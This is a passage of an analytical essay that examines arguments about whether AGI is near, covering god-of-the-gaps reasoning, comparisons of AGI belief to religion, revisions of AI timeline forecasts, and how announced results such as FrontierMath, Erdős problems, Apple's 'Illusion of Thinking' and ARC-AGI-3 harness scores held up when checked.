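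Bender thought that "emergent properties" had become "the respectable way of saying AGI". Google's executives were more careful on the programme. Manyika said of the chatbot, "There's nobody there." Pichai described two views, that the models only repeat what they have seen and that they show emergent properties, and he recommended humility.

### Arguing from scale

Another gap argument concerns the future:

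1. Larger models have gained skills that nobody planned.
2. Nobody knows what else a model needs in order to become AGI.
3. Therefore, making models larger will supply whatever is missing.

The title of de la Osa's (2025) essay, *AGI won't be engineered, it will emerge*, comes close to this conclusion. The essay itself is more careful about the premises and calls it a "partial truth" that scientists don't know how language models perform their feats.

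If we don't know what models still lack for AGI, we can't be sure that making them larger will provide it. For example, GPT-5 couldn't keep learning after its release, and a larger model built the same way might not be able to either.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus popularized the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* quotes Dreyfus, who defined it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at the end of it, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

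Each branch brings the monkey slightly closer to the moon, but climbing stops working at the top of the tree, and the monkey could not have learned this from the lower branches. In 1965 Dreyfus also compared AI researchers with alchemists, who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He pointed out that people did eventually make gold from lead, and did reach the moon, but by other methods. The first-step fallacy is therefore a reason to ask why the current method should reach AGI, not a reason to think that AGI is impossible.

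Advocates of scaling can point out that the loss has fallen predictably through many increases in model size, so it is reasonable to expect it to fall again with the next. But this supports expecting a better predictor of text. To expect AGI, we also have to assume that a low enough loss brings every ability AGI requires. Du and colleagues found a link between loss and test scores, which supports the assumption a little, but their twelve tests cover only a small part of human mental work. Someone who states this assumption openly is making a forecast, which may be wrong but is not an argument from ignorance.

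### Moving the line

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. They notice something people can do and machines can't, and define real intelligence as that ability. When a machine does it, they choose another ability. Coulson's warning about boundaries applies too, because anyone who defines human uniqueness by what machines can't do has to give up some of that uniqueness each time a machine succeeds, even though people haven't changed.

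Dreyfus liked to point out that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program in 1960. A later program, MacHack, beat Dreyfus, which he admitted "a trifle gracelessly", according to The New York Review of Books. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) has the headings "Computers Can't Play Chess" and "Nor Can Dreyfus".

Dreyfus did have a theory, so he wasn't arguing only from what people didn't understand. He thought that flexible activities such as understanding language couldn't be broken down into the definite steps a digital computer follows. His defenders can fairly say that he was right about the programs of 1965, which followed rules written by people, while today's models learn from examples. But he also argued that such work would require machines entirely different from digital computers, and today's language models run on digital computers.

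Some more recent views about what AI could not do became outdated much faster. In 2021 *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* listed "conversational companions" among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder to build than many expected. They are now ordinary products. Mind Matters (2021) described two arguments by the writer Erik Larson that AGI was nowhere near, one about the nature of inference and the other about human language. By 2026 people routinely held long conversations with AI, and AI had proved famous open theorems. Proof is only one kind of inference, so his argument about inference may still hold, but anyone who relies on it now should specify which kind AI still lacks.

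It can be reasonable to change a test. Chess looked like a sign of general intelligence because people need planning and concentration to play it well. Programs then won largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves, so winning at chess was a poor sign of general intelligence in a machine. Larson's view that chess and Go programs prove nothing about AGI is fair for that reason. But a sceptic who drops a test should explain what was wrong with it and why the replacement won't fail in the same way.

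It also matters when someone started to require autonomy for intelligence. Daily Nous quotes Chen and colleagues' argument that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still count as intelligent. The philosopher writing there thought this needed much more argument. Someone who adds the requirement only after models have passed every other test is probably changing their standard, unlike someone who has always required autonomy.

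### Where the comparison breaks down

A god-of-the-gaps argument uses God to explain what science hasn't, so a natural explanation takes God's place. But finding out how a model reasons wouldn't show that it doesn't reason. Coulson thought that God must be in the whole of nature or nowhere in it. Similarly, a model's intelligence has to consist of what its parts do, whether or not anyone understands them yet.

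When CBS asked Pichai why Google had released a system that it didn't fully understand, he replied that we don't fully understand the human mind either. Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", and it was a poor answer to a question about releasing a product. But we judge people intelligent by what they can do, without understanding their brains. So a system could be intelligent even if we don't understand how it works, but that lack of understanding isn't evidence that it is.

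Researchers can also test claims of emergence, which is hard to do with claims about God. Krakauer and colleagues suggest looking for simpler internal descriptions and for breaks in the usual scaling trend. If researchers searched thoroughly and found neither, that would count against emergence, but only slightly if their tools could detect very little of what happens inside a large model.

Sceptical explanations need evidence too. If nobody has looked inside a model, calling it "just autocomplete" explains its behaviour no better than calling it "emergent intelligence". *Against LLM Reductionism*, another forum post, objects to calling language models "just" autocomplete or "just" pattern matchers, and points to evidence that they can learn general algorithms and represent the world in ways similar to ours.

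### When is an unexplained fact good evidence?

Scientists often infer a hidden cause from something they can't explain. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus and calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit without an extra planet.

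Le Verrier's reasoning was sound both times, even though Vulcan didn't exist. Astronomers already knew that planets disturb each other's orbits, and he told them where to look. An inference from something unexplained needs a cause that we have independent reason to think could produce the effect, and a prediction that rival explanations don't make. Researchers also have to check more ordinary explanations, and their conclusion should go no further than the evidence. A surprising translation could support a claim about translation, but not one about AGI.

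M. Alex O. Vasilescu, a researcher at MIT, reasoned well about PaLM when she said that a model couldn't respond in Bengali unless its training data included Bengali or an overlapping language, such as Assamese or Hindi. She pointed to a familiar cause that anyone with the data could check, and the data did include Bengali. Google's claim that translation emerged could be made just as testable. A company with enough computing power could train a model as large as PaLM on plenty of Bengali and English text, with every translated sentence removed. If Google's claim is right, that model should still be able to translate between the two languages.

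## Does belief in AGI behave like a religion or a conspiracy theory?

The god-of-the-gaps comparison is about a single bad argument. Other critics compare belief in AGI to a religion or a conspiracy theory because of how believers behave. If these critics are right, financial incentives explain only part of what companies and researchers say, because the belief would persist without them.

### What the comparisons rest on

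In an October 2025 essay for MIT Technology Review, Will Douglas Heaven called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time, which is the best-known comparison of this kind. He argued that the idea is flexible enough to survive disappointment and that AGI's expected date keeps moving. He also argued that believers expect AGI to save the world or end it, and think they can see a truth other people miss.

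People who compare belief in AGI to a religion often cite the chants at OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, leading chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office. The chants show enthusiasm, but sales teams chant too, and chanting is little evidence of what Sutskever would have concluded if the models had stopped improving.

Conspiracy theories usually allege a secret plot, but AI companies advertise their plan to build AGI. The companies also do have some knowledge that outsiders lack. Though the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was internal, outsiders could check its proof, whereas the decisive evidence for a typical conspiracy theory never becomes public.

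In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular science books about robots and AI: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people will live there in purified bodies. In the AI version, people escape their bodies by copying their minds into machines. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same dream in the books of the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and among their successors today.

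A later article by Geraci, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, makes the stronger claim that these beliefs result from Judaeo-Christian beliefs that pervade Western culture. This is harder to show, because Chinese companies also pursue AGI in a country where Christianity has had much less influence, though they may have picked up the idea from California.

In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein adds digital gods, moral codes and threats of damnation to the list. He recalls that his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, used to say there was no God but "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future".

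Similarities like these don't show whether a belief is true, or even whether its holders ignore evidence. In 1967, for example, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years. The campaign had a devoted staff and promised something close to salvation, and it succeeded, with the last natural case occurring in 1977.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the older ones hope to remake human beings with technology and spread through space. The rationalists here are the community around the website LessWrong, who try to improve human reasoning, and effective altruists try to do the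 most good they can with their money and careers.

Globaia, which describes the seven using quotations from the paper, gives Ben Goertzel as an example of a cosmist. In 2010 he expected AI and mind uploading to offer "an indefinite lifespan to those who choose to leave biology behind". This closely resembles the idea of purified bodies that Geraci describes.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the paper's main thesis is that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. That history could help explain whom the promised utopia might leave out, but it can't show whether AGI is near. The summary also reports a practical argument, which doesn't depend on the history, that nobody can safely build a system with "undefined" uses. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads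 it has to carry, but there is no comparable list of demands for a machine meant to do everything.

People in the bundle also disagree about what to do. According to a review in Lawfare, Adam Becker describes Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge as loosely sharing a vision in which humanity either uses AI to turn whole galaxies into resources or becomes a resource itself. Kurzweil looks forward to such a future, while Yudkowsky wants to stop the race towards it. The ideology also doesn't determine how someone reads the evidence, since Goertzel has wanted AGI for decades and was still unimpressed by Astra.

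### How a group keeps a belief without paying for it

Dan Kahan, of Yale Law School, studies "identity-protective" thinking, in which people resist evidence that would set them against their own group. Disagreeing with friends about a distant question can hurt a person, while being wrong about it usually doesn't. In a 2013 study, Kahan and colleagues asked Americans to work out what a small table of numbers showed. People who were good at maths did better when the numbers were about a skin cream, but when the same numbers were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, they did well mainly if the right answer suited their politics. A community therefore can't rely on its members' intelligence to protect it from this bias.

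A group can also become too confident because its members rely on the same sources. If an engineer tells a forecaster that AI will soon automate research, and the forecaster tells a podcaster, a listener who follows all three may count one opinion three times.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI produce knowledge and decide what to trust. It identifies four channels through which this community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Online community-building includes web forums and careers advice, so someone can meet the arguments on a forum and then get help finding a job based on them. People who reject the arguments are therefore filtered out before any employer assesses them. Pr  competitions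 can attract outsiders, but the organisers choose the question.

In announcing a talk on this research, CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, described a culture in which moral convictions merge with claims to knowledge. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone may feel that doubting this in public is irresponsible, even when the doubt is reasonable. CITP also noted that the community's members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. A minister who hears the same warning from all three may think each reached it independently.

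Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Ahmed and colleagues describe four channels through which ideas spread, which helps in judging how much weight to give agreement. However, a true idea could spread through the same channels, and universities have their own fashions and gatekeepers.

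The last mechanism is making predictions that can't fail, like the undated promises behind deep hype. Setting a date only partly solves this, because believers can change it. William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return by March 1844, and when the month passed his followers settled on 22 October. Changing a date is therefore weak evidence of an open mind, though it is stronger evidence if someone does it before the deadline and can name the measurement that persuaded them.

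### Forecasters who changed their dates

Several well-known forecasters have revised their AI timelines. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts fifteen sets of forecasts, including its own. From 2023 to early 2025 most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025 Amodei, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Peter Wildeford, and the forecasting site Metaculus all moved theirs later. Only Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

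The chart has a selection problem because it includes only people who published at least two precise forecasts. FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't give precise dates, and rarely revise them when they do. It also admits that its shared definition of AGI is "a bit of a stretch" for some forecasters. The chart is good evidence that some believers change their minds, but weak evidence of how many do.

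In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Before the end of 2025, with more than a year still to go, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates, to their own disadvantage. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that news reports had misrepresented the change, since they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

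In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) explained his own revised timeline that August. He relied on METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. A model with a "time horizon" of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a human expert five hours. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. The horizon was instead doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up but without the large jump he had considered possible.

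In 2026, by contrast, AI appeared to progress faster than Ajeya Cotra had forecast. On 14 January, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, she predicted that the longest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. However, Opus 4.6's true time horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also works at METR now, so she isn't an outside user of its numbers.

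AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, covers the same months. It forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median, the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both cited new METR results. Kokotajlo also changed his view of what AI would need to do to reach this point. He had thought it would need to handle tasks of about three years with 80% reliability, but he cut that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

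The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The forecasters attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted that a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance even under their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would arrive before 2029. After the revision, all the forecasters in the group thought such an AI was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

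People with an unfalsifiable belief don't make a 4% forecast that they then have to explain. But this error was comfortable for people already known for short timelines, because it meant their original warning had been closer than they thought. Their move in 2025 away from the scenario that had made them famous is better evidence that they respond to results they don't like.

### Did they follow the evidence or one another?

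Forecasters who read the same METR results should revise their forecasts in the same direction, so a shared shift doesn't show that they copied each other. But relying on the same evidence does make their agreement less informative. If the errors of fifteen forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts is only about as informative as averaging two independent ones, since 15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.5) is roughly 1.9. Nobody knows the real correlation, but these forecasters share data and often read each other's posts.

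Some of them also say openly that they defer to each other. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Kokotajlo guessed that programmers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, and that AI would be able to replace them once the speed-up reached twentyfold. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the gain over normal speed was doubling every three and a half months. He chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the doubling was slower. That choice moves the date about six months later in the simplest version of their model, so deferring to friends made this forecast less dramatic.

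The three forecasters also warned that they might have chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results before choosing, although Lifland saw the output of a simple model before setting some of his numbers. An online discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a small example of how people can anchor on each other. A commenter placed his own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked his numbers more carefully and found that placement was inaccurate.

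These forecasts also draw on sources with a stake in the outcome. The Anthropic survey put the speed-up for programmers at about fourfold, while a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's twofold estimate lies between the two. In April the group had also given a little weight to company researchers who expected automated research soon. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected it by 2029, that would be a good reason for doubt, so it must be some evidence that some people did. The reasoning is valid, but the researchers' expectations can't count for much, given who chooses to work there.

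The November revisions show how widely one shared source can influence people's views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several people who reconsidered after the METR report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (2026) told military readers in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought it might come as soon as the following year. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

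Mowshowitz thought people should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. He asked whether they had needed "three people from METR" to believe it. It seems reasonable that they did, since the companies had more to gain from being believed than METR had. He also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Members of a group that just echoed its leaders would be unlikely to argue about this in public.

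FutureSearch raises a problem with forecasts that keep moving in one direction. A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she expects to move her date earlier next month, she should move it now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people were holding back. From 2023 to 2026 the direction reversed twice, which looks more like a response to events than steady movement towards a doctrine. But in 2026 nearly all the revisions were towards earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes himself among those who had been too slow. If forecasters were holding back, they may have been afraid of sounding like believers.

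The evidence therefore fits a community that reacts to measurements but relies on very few of them. To find out how much its members copy each other, researchers could show each member a new METR result privately and collect their forecasts before they discuss it.

### What sceptics said would change their minds

The same test applies to people who have long doubted that AGI is near. François Chollet, an AI researcher who thinks language models are the wrong route to AGI, has given one of the clearest answers. In December 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. An OpenAI model had just done well on his first ARC-AGI benchmark. He called the result a genuine breakthrough, but said it wasn't AGI because the model still failed some very easy tasks.

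His organisation, ARC Prize, then made harder tests. His stated condition requires someone to keep trying to write such tests, although doing so can look like changing the standard. He could also be proved wrong under that condition, because the supply of new tests could run out. With enhanced tools, Astra came close to a perfect score on the third test, and the AGI Society reports that it also used fewer actions than the median human.

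Another of Chollet's claims is much harder to test. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, quoted his earlier remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing the industry into language models. We can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had done something else, so even if AGI arrived tomorrow, he could still say it would have come sooner by another route.

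Marcus has named conditions too. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to reliably turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. It makes Marcus's prediction look much less safe, though it doesn't settle that part of the bet, which covers arbitrary published proofs.

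Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He denied that it meant AGI, because Alpöge had guided the work for months and, in Marcus's view, AI could not have done it alone. This is a fair response from someone who accepts the result, and critics can hold him to it. An equally important proof produced without expert guidance would remove his stated reason, though it wouldn't by itself prove that AGI had arrived.

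The phrase "stochastic parrots" gives sceptics no such test. Gebru helped introduce it in a 2021 paper, which argued that language models stitch words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase sarcastically in his headline, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and many readers scolded him for insulting the models. Someone who still believes the 2021 description can say that a system proved the theorem without reference to meaning. This is consistent, but if even that proof doesn't count against the description, it is hard to see which achievement would.

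De Toffoli and Duede responded to the same proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. The magazine called this a "radical new definition", which makes it sound as if it was invented after the machine succeeded. But before language models existed, philosophers had raised similar worries about the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians proved in 1976 by having a computer check a huge number of cases. The objection is about what mathematics is for, and doesn't settle how capable the models are.

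The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) he rejects the parrot label and confident predictions that progress is about to "hit a wall", a phrase from the title of a 2022 essay by Marcus. He accepts that believers have been right about the direction of AI and that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. He disagrees with them about speed and scale, which events can settle. If no AI can replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, that will count against the AI Futures Project and somewhat in Williams's favour.

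## What happened when announced breakthroughs were checked?

Forecasts about AGI can take years to test, but outsiders can sometimes check an announced result within a day. Six well-known announcements between 2023 and 2026 show what kinds of mistakes were published and how long they lasted. They are well known partly because people argued about them, so we can't use them to estimate how often companies exaggerate.

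### Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI"

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, fourteen Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had spent months with an early version of the model, and their paper called GPT-4 an early, incomplete AGI. Musk later cited the paper in his lawsuit. In its examples, GPT-4 proved in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers, wrote code that drew a unicorn, and explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

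"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper, tested an early version of GPT-4 on new questions because the model might have seen the answers to standard tests during training. This was sensible, but it also let the researchers choose which answers to print, and readers couldn't tell how many less impressive ones they had left out. The researchers acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders couldn't properly repeat the work because OpenAI kept training the model before releasing it and never published the version the researchers had used. A worse answer from the released GPT-4 therefore wouldn't prove the paper wrong about the earlier version.

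"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Microsoft's paper on GPT-4, reports some of the model's failures. When the researchers asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 answered 88 instead of 92, and it got only 58 of 100 similar sums right without showing its working. The researchers were therefore free to publish bad results, at least in a paper with a favourable title. Outsiders can't know whether Microsoft, with its large stake in OpenAI, would have published a paper concluding that GPT-4 was nowhere near AGI. If it would have held back that conclusion, the favourable one is weaker evidence, but the arithmetic scores are informative either way.

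No later test settled whether GPT-4 was an early AGI, because the researchers had set no threshold that it could fail to reach. GPT-4's individual skills are now ordinary in chatbots, but that doesn't settle the question either.

### o3 and the benchmark OpenAI paid for

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, unpublished maths problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Until that day, OpenAI and Epoch AI had not disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

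Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing as a separate test. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only ahead of the o3 launch. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know OpenAI was involved.

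OpenAI had the solutions and could have trained o3 on them. The Decoder reported that it had promised not to, but only verbally. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said that he personally believed the score, but that the institute couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model itself. A verbal promise to a contractor is weak protection, so OpenAI's funding was a good reason to wait for that test, though it wasn't evidence of cheating.

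Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The o3 that customers could use scored about 10%. Gülen (2025) gives an innocent explanation for much of the gap. In December, OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that the higher score, 25%, came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model work for much longer on each problem. OpenAI's published results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. Both scores may well have been accurate, but people who remembered only the 25% expected a better product than they got.

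By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest problems, far above the 10% or 25% disputed earlier. OpenAI had paid for harder FrontierMath problems too, so people could again suspect that access to the solutions had raised its score. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 78% and 88%, depending on the version of OpenAI's post. Anthropic had not commissioned the problems, and Epoch AI couldn't share OpenAI's questions and answers without permission. If seeing the solutions explained most of a high score, Anthropic's model should have done far worse.

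### Ten problems that someone had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, first author of the "Sparks" paper and by then at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 was very good at searching the mathematical literature. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that the mathematician Mark Sellke next wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

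Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him explaining that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

Dropping the words "listed as" made the claim much stronger. Weil may simply have misread Sellke. But he could have found the mistake by opening any of the papers GPT-5 had found, and someone who hopes for a breakthrough has less reason to check. Some critics then understated what the model had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had "simply scraped answers off the internet". Finding ten papers that the list's keeper had missed is useful, and it was roughly what Bubeck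 had first claimed.

AI later solved open Erdős problems. In May 2026 a large team described a system in which a language model proposes proofs and a computer checks each step. The system had solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists computer-checked solutions to three more, numbers 146, 180 and 183. Weil's claim was false when he made it, but his mistake didn't show that AI was incapable of original mathematics, which it produced within seven months.

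### Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

Sceptical claims can also come from companies with a stake in the outcome. In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Apple was behind its rivals in AI and had recently delayed an improved version of Siri, so it stood to gain if people thought their best models were overrated. However, several of the same researchers had published similar criticism in 2024, before the delay.

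"The Illusion of Thinking" tested language models on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The models solved small puzzles and failed completely on large ones. Near the point of failure they also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Gary Marcus asked whether the paper was a "knockout blow" for language models.

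The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came out within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude and later explained that it had started as a joke and contained errors. Its best objection was that Apple's researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

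Lawsen also objected that the full list of moves for a large tower wouldn't fit within the models' output limits. This is true of fifteen disks, which take 32,767 moves, but the models were already failing at around eight to ten. The scoring explains more of those failures, because Apple's researchers counted only complete solutions, the same scoring used in the arithmetic tests behind the emergence dispute. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish an eight-disk puzzle about 8% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle almost never. But the length of the answers can't be the whole explanation, because one model solved the 31-move tower and failed a river crossing that takes only 11 moves.

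In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated Apple's tests. When they used only river crossings that could be solved, the models solved versions with more than a hundred pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at about eight disks. Apple's researchers had therefore found a real weakness in the models of 2025, but had exaggerated it by including unsolvable puzzles, a mistake that suited their employer.

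When Lawsen asked the models to write a program that prints the moves instead of listing each move, they succeeded with fifteen disks. Whether that counts depends on whether we want to know what a model can do alone or with the help users normally give it.

### Two scores for the same model

People disagreed on the same question about Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of puzzle games. Players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so it isn't simply the share of games solved.

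ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores, both from tests ARC Prize ran itself. Each set used a different "harness", the software that connects the model to the game and determines what is kept in the model's memory.

| How much Astra reasoned | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

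The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score on this harness, 62.7%, therefore measures how well it performs when it has to manage its own memory, and anyone can compare it with other companies' scores. (Chollet posted 66%, but the published table has 62.7%.) The 99.9% score comes from a setup in which Astra's private reasoning carries over from one request to the next and the software summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. That setup is closer to what OpenAI's customers use, and the run cost less.

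OpenAI had argued for these settings in July, before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. It found that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. With the two settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that an average human tester would score 48%.

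OpenAI had a reason to look for faults in this test, but the one it found is real, at least for anyone who wants to know how the product will perform. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out each provider's special settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

OpenAI's launch post was harder to defend. Its results table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The post mentioned Astra's different settings only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had repeated this comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

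Strands Agents says its own harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from about 30% to 99.95%. If so, a near-perfect score doesn't distinguish Astra from an older model with a good harness. Some harnesses work only on the games they were built for. In one of ARC Prize's tests, according to Noqta, a harness tuned to particular games scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. This criticism doesn't apply to OpenAI's settings, because they are general and any developer can switch them on.

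ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize takes donations from AI laboratories and says they don't affect its scoring, which is easier to believe because it published the lower number on the day of the launch.

Other numbers in the launch post were much harder to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed several of the numbers after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some changes made Anthropic's models look worse and others made them look better. OpenAI said that such scores vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had corrected them to give its best estimates. This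 may be true, but the technical documentation didn't give the number of questions in the internal test, so outsiders could do little to check the explanation.

### Proofs that a computer can check

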